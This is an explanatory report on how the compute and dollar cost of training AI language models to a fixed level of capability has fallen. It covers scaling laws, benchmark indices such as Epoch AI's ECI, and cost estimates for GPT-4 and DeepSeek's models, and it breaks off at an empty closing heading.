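# The falling cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of capability

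## What it means for a model to become cheaper to train

Training an AI model to a given level of ability costs less each year. A group that wants to match a system from three years ago needs less computation than the original developers did, and pays less for each unit of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. The cost of training a program to label pictures from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

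The fall is harder to measure for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Published estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold. Over three years, the low estimate would leave about a quarter of the original computation, and the high one about one part in 200,000. The two estimates may not measure the same thing.

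### What a training run computes

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. In pre-training, the first, general stage, developers run the model on a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. In post-training, they train it further, usually on much less data, to shape it for tasks, dialogue and reasoning.

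Pre-training has historically used nearly all the computation in training a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), and estimated that the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Frontier developers have since put far more effort into training for reasoning, but a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that there is too little public data on post-training compute to identify a trend. Most published figures for "training compute" are therefore, in practice, figures for pre-training.

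The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain how to count them. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

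training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while the paper reports 5.76 × 10²³. The rule leaves out some operations, but an error of this size is small compared with the factors of ten and a hundred discussed later.

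Chinchilla and Gopher had about the same compute budget, but Chinchilla did markedly better across a wide range of tests. The main difference was how their developers split the budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that this correction alone cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. The correction is a clear example of algorithmic progress, since it needed no new chip or kind of network.

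The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the best training result from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on more tokens, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla but was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024). By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times Chinchilla's total. A released model may therefore have used more compute than it needed to reach its level of capability, so any study that estimates the cost of a capability from released models may overestimate the minimum.

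### Loss and the scaling law

The usual measure of how well pre-training has gone is the cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to each token of a test text based on the tokens before it, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Perplexity, which is easier to interpret, is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which is the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.

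Loss falls as a power of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of such a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below (text is partly unpredictable), and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of real training runs. If one subtracts the floor and plots the remainder on logarithmic axes, the result is close to a straight line with slope −α. Hoffmann and colleagues use a version with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

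L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. (The constants A and α differ from those in the first formula.) Gopher's training put too much compute into shrinking the second term and too little into shrinking the third. The slope can differ between experimental settings, so the formula is not a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local description of the data.

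The exponent α is small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a value of about 0.05 for compute, using a formula without a floor. At that value, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, and lowering it by 10% takes about eight times the compute. A better method that lowers the loss by 10% on the same compute budget therefore saves about an eightfold increase in compute. Small improvements in loss translate into large savings, but a 1% error in measuring the loss also becomes an error of about 20% in the estimated saving.

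### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers call this saving the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model on compute C without the improvement, using that compute as well as possible, and record its performance.
2. Train a model on the same compute with the improvement, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the better performance without the improvement.
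4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model performs like an ordinary model with five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it from the other side, which suits the question of cost better. If the new method needs only C/f to match what the old method achieves with C, the gain is f. On a graph of performance against compute (with compute on a logarithmic axis) the new curve is the old one moved sideways, to the left, by the factor f. In the formula, the new method with compute C gives the loss that the old method gives with fC:

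L_new(C) = L∞ + A × f^(−α) × C^(−α)

A gain in training efficiency leaves the floor and slope of the scaling curve unchanged but reduces the part of the loss above the floor for a given amount of compute. With α at 0.05, a threefold gain reduces that part by about 5%.

The two definitions give the same number only if the curve moves by the same factor everywhere. The gain from some innovations, which researchers call scale-dependent, changes with the size of the training run, so a value of f for them means little without the budget at which it was measured. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the training compute, because many improvements help with a narrow set of tasks, while more pre-training tends to help with most tasks.

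### Yearly factors and halving times

Some studies report a yearly factor and others a halving time, the time in which the compute for a fixed level falls by half. If the halving time is h months,

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

and, going the other way, h = 12 / log₂(yearly factor).

| Yearly fall in compute | Halving time | Total fall over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | about 18 months | 4-fold |
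| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 22-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold |
| 60-fold | 2 months | about 216,000-fold |

Converting a yearly rate to a halving time can show that two estimates are closer than they look. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed at a rate of about 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Epoch AI's halving time of eight months. Four-fold a year is a halving time of six months, only two months shorter than Epoch AI's.

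Small differences in the estimated rate compound into large ones over several years. Ho and colleagues, who estimated the eight-month halving time, give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Those limits correspond to yearly reductions in compute of 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. After three years, the compute needed would have fallen about 150-fold at the faster rate and about 6-fold at the slower one.

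### From FLOP to dollars

The computing cost of a training run is the FLOP it needs divided by the FLOP a dollar buys. Better algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, and cheaper hardware increases the FLOP per dollar. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that these two gains multiply.

Suppose that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year and that the compute for a fixed level falls 3-fold. The cost then falls 1.3 × 3 = 3.9-fold a year, or about 59-fold over three years, and a run that cost $10 million comes down to about $170,000. Cheaper hardware alone would have brought it to about $4.6 million, and better algorithms and data alone to about $370,000. In halving times, roughly 32 months for hardware and 7.6 months for algorithms and data combine to 6.1 months. (The reciprocals add, so the faster process dominates.)

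The ImageNet example allows a rough check against real prices. A fall from over $1,000 to $5 in four years is about 3.8-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also report that the compute needed for the same 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or 2.5-fold a year, and that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives about 3.6-fold a year. The periods differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the multiplication is unlikely to be badly wrong. Any single estimate can change a good deal depending on what goes into the dollar figure, such as whether the developer rents or owns its chips and how much of their peak speed the run achieves.

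### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two different things, and a study of one can mislead about the other.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the least compute anyone has used to train a model to a level of capability that an earlier model already reached. Researchers can observe it fairly directly by using release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute to find the model that has reached each level with the least compute so far.

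Frontier progress is the gain that better algorithms and data give to the most capable models at a given compute budget. Researchers usually express it as "effective compute", the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to get the same result. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 and that algorithms became about 25 times as efficient. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Nobody in 2012 ran an experiment that large, so researchers have to infer the algorithmic part, usually as the growth in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method with how economists estimate productivity growth, and argues that the simple version fails when gains depend on scale.

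Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can produce catch-up progress without advancing the frontier. If a company's largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, it can distil the resulting model into a smaller one that is nearly as capable, with much less compute. But according to Epoch AI's post, distillation does not help the company get a better model out of its next 10²⁵ FLOP.

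Catch-up progress affects who can build a model that matches the frontier of a few years ago. A university or small company attempting this can use research published since then and, where it can get them, the outputs of stronger models. Catch-up progress measures how much these resources have lowered the cost of reaching the old level of capability. Frontier progress instead affects how capable the next leading model will be.

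Leading developers have increased their training budgets even as the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has fallen. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", in which a fixed level of performance takes less money over time, from a "performance effect", in which a fixed sum of money buys more performance. Both effects come from the same shift in the relationship between spending and performance, and larger budgets add to the performance that large developers gain from it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times Chinchilla's total.

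Even with hardware improving 1.3-fold a year, 5-fold annual growth in compute raises spending on the newest model almost 4-fold a year. At these illustrative rates, if a frontier run costs $10 million today, a frontier run in three years will cost about $570 million, and matching today's model will cost about $170,000.

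## How studies hold capability fixed

To show that a model trained for $170,000 is as capable as one trained for $10 million, researchers need a measure on which the two perform equally. They use loss, a score on one test, or an index built from many tests. The choice of measure can change the measured fall in compute several-fold.

### Loss on a fixed text

Loss is the most precise of these measures, and researchers can record it even for models too small to answer an exam question. It therefore suits small experiments. For example, competitors in the contest to train the small model nanoGPT as fast as possible must reach a fixed loss.

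Losses per token are comparable only if the text and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) are the same. Suppose one tokenizer splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. If two models, one using each tokenizer, predict the passage equally well, with a total loss of 500 nats, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that gap could be mistaken for an almost 90-fold difference in training compute. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models the same loss, 0.5 nats per character.

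The choice of test text is harder to correct for. A model whose training data resembles the test text gets a lower loss, so better data may produce a large measured gain on one text and none on another. Loss is also a poor measure of usefulness, because it averages over every token, and most tokens are easy words that don't affect whether a proof or a program is right. Post-training can make a model worse at predicting web pages while making it far better at following instructions.

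### Scores on a single benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. It is closer to what users want from a model, but it works only over a limited range of ability. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that a typical benchmark takes one to three years to saturate, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set modelled on an American maths competition. By August 2025 GPT-5 scored about 90% on the harder set, so neither test could have tracked progress over the whole period.

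A single benchmark score can mislead even in the middle of its range. Epoch AI lists Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, from 2024, at 35% on GSM8K and Meta's Llama 2-13B, a 2023 model with 26 times as many parameters, at 34%. A study using only GSM8K would treat the two as equally capable, but they are 21 points apart on Epoch AI's broader index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A model may also score well because its training prepared it for the test. Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers get into the training text, so the model can recall them. Training to the test occurs when developers use practice material that resembles the benchmark, which may improve the score without improving much else. Both tend to favour newer models, because a model trained before the test existed couldn't have benefited from either. As a result, the compute needed to reach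 a fixed level of capability appears to fall faster than it does.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They split 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later into nine on which at least one large developer had reported results and ten on which none had. If developers tune their models to the tests they advertise, the models should look more able on the nine. The models did look more able on them, but only by 0.12 units on the paper's scale of ability, which is two to three months of progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large.

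That result is only partly reassuring. Across three families of Llama models, the paper finds that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units of ability on average. A gap of 0.12 units therefore corresponds to about a twofold difference in compute, which matters a good deal when comparing two models released a few months apart. The average may also hide differences between developers. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. Studies of catch-up progress rely heavily on open-weight models because they are often the ones with enough public information to estimate their training compute.

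Keeping a test's tasks or answers private makes copying harder, but developers can still practise on similar tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, raised the weight of such tests from 40% to 45% in version 4.3 of its index.

### Putting different tests on one scale

An index that combines many benchmarks can cover a longer period than any one of them. The difficulty is that old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and links them with an S-shaped curve:

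score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the questions are similarly difficult, so scores rise quickly once models reach that level. A computer searches for the values that bring predicted scores closest to the real ones.

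Many sets of values fit equally well, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore use one benchmark as an anchor, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. They set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The table uses their fitted abilities for three models and adds an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4.

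| Model | Ability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 93% |

Now suppose that a new model has taken only the harder test and scored 69%. Turning the equation round gives its ability:

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α = 2 + 0.8/4 = 2.2

The model's expected score on WinoGrande is 90%, though nobody has tested it there. Researchers can estimate this because other models have been tested on both benchmarks, and their scores determine the difficulty of one relative to the other.

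The example also shows why scores near the top carry little information. One extra percentage point moves the estimated ability by 0.16 units at 93% on WinoGrande, but by only 0.01 at 50% on the harder test. The fit therefore depends mostly on tests of roughly the right difficulty for each model.

Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes one unit in the paper equal to about 24 points on the index. The index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's value can shift slightly when it adds new results for other models.

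A single number for ability is a simplification. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curve accounts for about 71% of the variation on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. The ability estimates also depend on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

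### Plain averages and changing versions

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, which makes it easier to understand than an ECI value. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). All models are scored on much the same tests. But a percentage point on an easy test counts as much as a point on a hard one with the same weight, and the total has meaning only for that set of tests.

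The set changes often because tests saturate. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the leading model then scored 51. Such a change can lower a model's score even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that averages 66 on ten equally weighted tests, with 90 on each of the three easiest, would drop to 48 if it scored 30 on each of their replacements. A researcher who kept 66 as the threshold for later models would then be requiring much more capability than before.

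Smaller revisions also affect scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that version 4.1.1, which introduced better grading models and updated one test, raised scores slightly. A study can avoid the problem by using only one version, but then it has fewer models to compare. In Raschka's gallery of model designs (*AA Intelligence Index*), 87 entries have a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 of them had a total score under version 5.0 in early November 2026.

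The ECI handles new benchmarks better because it estimates their difficulty from models that were also tested on older ones, though it still needs that overlap. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well.

### Equal scores, unequal models

Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. The model has 27 billion parameters and scored one point below two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. A similar score doesn't mean the small model could replace either of the large ones in every use.

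Models with the same ECI can have different strengths. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have an ECI of 139.2 at particular thinking settings. But on the OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-5 nano scored 74% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58%. Someone who wanted a maths assistant would not regard them as equal, and their matching ECI suggests that GPT-5 nano is relatively weaker on other tests.

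Small models are probably weaker on rare facts, because they have fewer parameters in which to store them. An index can easily hide this weakness. In version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, accuracy on a test of factual recall has a weight of 10%, so a model that falls 20 points behind on it loses only two points overall, and a lead of about 13 points on the main coding test makes up for that.

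Models that score almost the same on short questions can differ widely on long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of jobs, and one at 95% finishes 8%. Average scores can also hide differences in reliability. A model that solves 60% of the tasks every time gets the same average as a model that solves every task on 60% of its attempts, but only the first is dependable on any task.

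### Thinking time in place of training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often give better answers. The computation used to run a model, called inference compute, can therefore replace some of the computation used to train it. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an ECI of 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens, although the training run is the same in both cases. Its score on the OTIS Mock AIME rises from 36% to 78%.

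A gain of 4.4 points corresponds to roughly three times the training compute, based on the relation between compute and ability that Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models. The multiple ranges from 2.5 to 5 depending on the model family, and the conversion is rough because Llama models are not Claude models. Longer thinking also has diminishing returns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.1 points from its first 16,000 tokens of thinking, 0.8 from the next 16,000 and only 0.1 from a further doubling to 64,000.

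The compute saved in training can be large compared with the extra compute needed to use the model. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes about 10²³ FLOP to train and one with 300 billion takes about 10²⁵, a hundred times as much. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. If the smaller model could match the larger by writing 30,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, each answer would take three times as much compute, but the builder would have to produce about nine billion answers to use up the saving from training. A company with a popular chatbot might produce that many, but someone who needs a few thousand answers would not.

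A study can handle differences in inference compute in two defensible ways. It can compare models at the same inference budget, measured in tokens, FLOP or dollars per answer. This usually gives a lower rate, because it excludes most of the benefit of longer thinking from the measured fall in training compute. Or it can allow any budget and take each model at its best setting. This gives a higher rate because newer models, unlike most older ones, can use long thinking well. If the training compute needed for some level of capability fell 100-fold in two years with any budget allowed, the rate would be 10-fold a year. If longer thinking accounted for a factor of three, the rate at a fixed budget would be about 5.8-fold a year.

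The main indices lean towards the second convention. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow but caps other models at 16,384. Ho and colleagues used a model's highest score when it had several from different settings. Part of the fall in training cost measured with either index is therefore cost that has moved from training to use.

### Measuring who could reproduce a dangerous capability

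The best measure for this purpose is a direct test of the capability, with a threshold set at the level where harm becomes possible. The study should allow any inference budget the builder could afford, since an attacker may need only a few successes. It should also use the smallest training run that produces a model able to pass the test, even if that model is poor at everything else.

A general index is only a proxy for such a test, and it can understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field, so a narrow and dangerous model could arrive earlier and more cheaply than the index implies. A small model might also match an older one's index score but still lack the rare knowledge or the reliability over long tasks that a real attack requires.

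A general capability index may barely measure skill at cyberattacks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. Even a specialised index may cover only part of the skill. An attacker has to find a weakness and then write code that exploits it, but the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mostly measure how well models write exploits.

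The specialised indices also cannot give separate long-run rates, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that a model is unusually good at cyberattacks for its general ability, but not whether the cost of training cyber skills is falling faster than the cost of training other skills.

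## What is counted in the dollar cost of a training run

Published figures for the cost of GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because analysts include different expenses.

The narrowest figures cover only the final run, which produces the released model. The simplest way to price it is to multiply the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by the hourly rent of a chip. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so some analysts count the electricity used and the value the chips lose during the run (amortisation). Broader figures add staff pay, usually along with the computing used for experiments. The broadest cover the whole programme, including failed runs, data and the purchase of the thousands of linked chips (the cluster) on which the model trains.

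### Rent and loss of value

The standard method comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They studied 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out, and collected 142 rental and purchase prices for chips. For the hardware, they prefer an amortised cost:

hardware cost ≈ V × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10

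V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the server and the network. The depreciation rate r is 0.14 powers of ten a year, which matches the rate at which newer chips give more computation per dollar. Since r × ln 10 is about 0.32, a year (8,760 hours) of training costs about 32% of the chip's starting value.

For example, Nvidia's A100 chip sold for $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply that price by 1.66 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network, which gives about $30,600. If training starts a year later, this hardware is worth 72% of that, or about $22,000, and each hour of training on one chip costs about 80 cents. A run of a million chip-hours costs about $0.8 million plus electricity, which on average makes up 9% of the total for the final run.

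Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average as those from the amortised formula. A cloud company's prices have to cover its buildings and the hours when nobody rents its chips, and they include a profit. The formula leaves these out. If a developer's chips stand idle for half the year, they still lose value, but the formula doesn't count that loss in the cost of any run.

The gap between amortised cost and rental price is much larger for some developers than for others. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, used rental prices and got $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, as Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024) reports. The choice of method therefore changes which model counts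 as more expensive. Google designs its own chips, which Cottier and colleagues think cost it only about $5,000 each, but a customer renting them pays a market price.

The choice between the amortised and rental methods matters much less for trends. The cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 by the amortised method (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5-fold by the rental method. Estimates for single models are far less certain. Cottier and colleagues think the true amortised cost of a model trained on graphics chips (GPUs) could be 0.3 to 4 times their estimate. They could check few of their figures against real bills. For Meta's OPT-175B, the developers' logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million by the rental method and $0.7 million by the amortised method.

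### GPT-4 under each convention

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% (counting their shares in the company) and energy 2–6%. For GPT-4 the hardware part came to $90 million, so the total was probably between $140 million and $190 million. That fits a 2023 remark by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

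*Report on Frontier Model Training* uses a still broader measure, the amount a developer has to invest to produce a frontier model at all. It puts this at half a billion dollars for GPT-4.

| What the figure covers | Cost of GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, cloud rental | $78 million | AI Index, in Campus Technology |
| Final run, rental with a long commitment | about $60 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
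| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| All development, amortised hardware only | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| All development, with energy and staff | about $140–190 million | calculated from their cost shares |
| Total investment needed | about $500 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

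In the last two rows, the total investment is smaller than the cluster cost it should include. The two figures come from different analysts, and *Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the hardware at only about $500 million. Cottier and colleagues consider their purchase estimates accurate to within a factor of two, so the two sources don't clearly disagree.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the amortised cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is about 2-fold a year, a little slower than the earlier trend. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million for 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or about $2 an hour. Such estimates are getting harder to make because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, the amount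 of data or the training time for several of their largest models.

### How much computing goes to experiments

Before a final run, developers test ideas on smaller models, and some of their large runs fail. Based on only a few cases, Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total computing for a model is between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run, with a middle value of 2.2. OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The final run of BLOOM, an open research project's model, used 37% of the project's energy.

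Newer figures for whole companies suggest a much larger share for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of released models at 9.6% of that. It makes the same calculation for two Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Final runs made up 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year, and 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent.

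The OpenAI figure is rough. The spending totals come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some of the cost over time. The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, probably the largest of them, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Still, even at several times the central estimate, final runs would be less than half of a $5 billion budget.

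A company's research budget also pays for basic research, models it never releases and ideas it will use in later models, so a share of 10% doesn't mean that developing one model costs ten times as much as its final run. The 10% is also a share of spending, not of FLOP. Denain and Wu note that chips stand idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. For a single model, the multiple of 2.2 is probably more accurate than 10, though judging by the company figures, it may be too low for a frontier developer.

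### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that it described as comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of the final training run as $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

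The hours are plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to predict 2.5 million hours for a model of V3's size and data. It prices them at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a lower cost per hour. The predicted hours depend on DeepSeek's statement that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which outsiders can't verify from the published model.

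The technical report states that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". It also lists no cost for staff or for the model from DeepSeek's R1 series that served as a teacher in post-training. The sum covers only about 57 days' use of the 2,048-chip cluster. Buying the cluster would have cost about $82 million if each chip, with its server and network, cost $40,000 (an illustrative price).

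The figure for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, is narrower still. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a paper whose supplement puts the training cost at $294,000. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out, this comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives a breakdown of 198 hours for a first version, 80 hours for R1 itself and 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data. With 512 chips, the number in most reports, that makes about 147,000 chip-hours, and at $2 an hour the cost is $295,000. (BestHub gives 648 chips, but then the sum doesn't work out.)

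Dollar figures often cover only one stage of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It excludes the cost of the previous stage, in which the developers continued pre-training the base model on 7.5 trillion tokens.

Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. These estimates can be consistent with the $5.6 million figure. If V3's final run used the same share of research computing as the final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on computing, excluding staff. Estimates in the hundreds of millions are plausible only if they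 include buying a lot of hardware, probably more than the one cluster that trained V3.

### Costs for a follower and for a newcomer

Which costs to count depends on who wants to build the model. A follower is a company that already has a team and access to chips and wants to match an older model. Its extra cost is the rent or depreciation of the chips for the final run, plus the experiments it can't avoid. It doesn't have to repeat all of the pioneer's experiments, because it can use published research and the outputs of stronger models. Denain and Wu point out that it can also use rumours and even the knowledge that something is possible.

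The evidence that followers save much is weak. If they did, final runs should take a larger share of their research spending than at OpenAI. Z.ai hardly fits this. MiniMax does, but its share would drop to about 12% without its video models. But both companies were trying to build competitive new models, and a follower who only wants to match a model from three years ago has an easier job. For that case I would multiply the rental cost of the final run by about 2, with a range of 1.2 to 4. A run like V3's would then cost about $12 million.

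A newcomer without a team also has to pay for people. Cottier and colleagues assume a typical $330,000 a year for a researcher or engineer at a leading company. Hiring 50 people for a year at that rate would cost $16.5 million, more than the $12 million for computing. Cheaper computing therefore helps a newcomer much less than the headline rates suggest. If the computing bill fell tenfold, to $1.2 million, the total would fall only from $28.5 million to $17.7 million. A smaller team would reduce the total further, but better algorithms don't directly reduce salaries.

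A newcomer can avoid buying a cluster if someone will rent it one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips for Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12 million, provided the builder could rent 4,096 linked chips for two months. A government that wants its own hardware, or a group that no cloud company will serve, has to pay the purchase price, which for GPT-4's cluster was about 20 times the amortised cost of the run.

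### How mixed conventions produce a false fall

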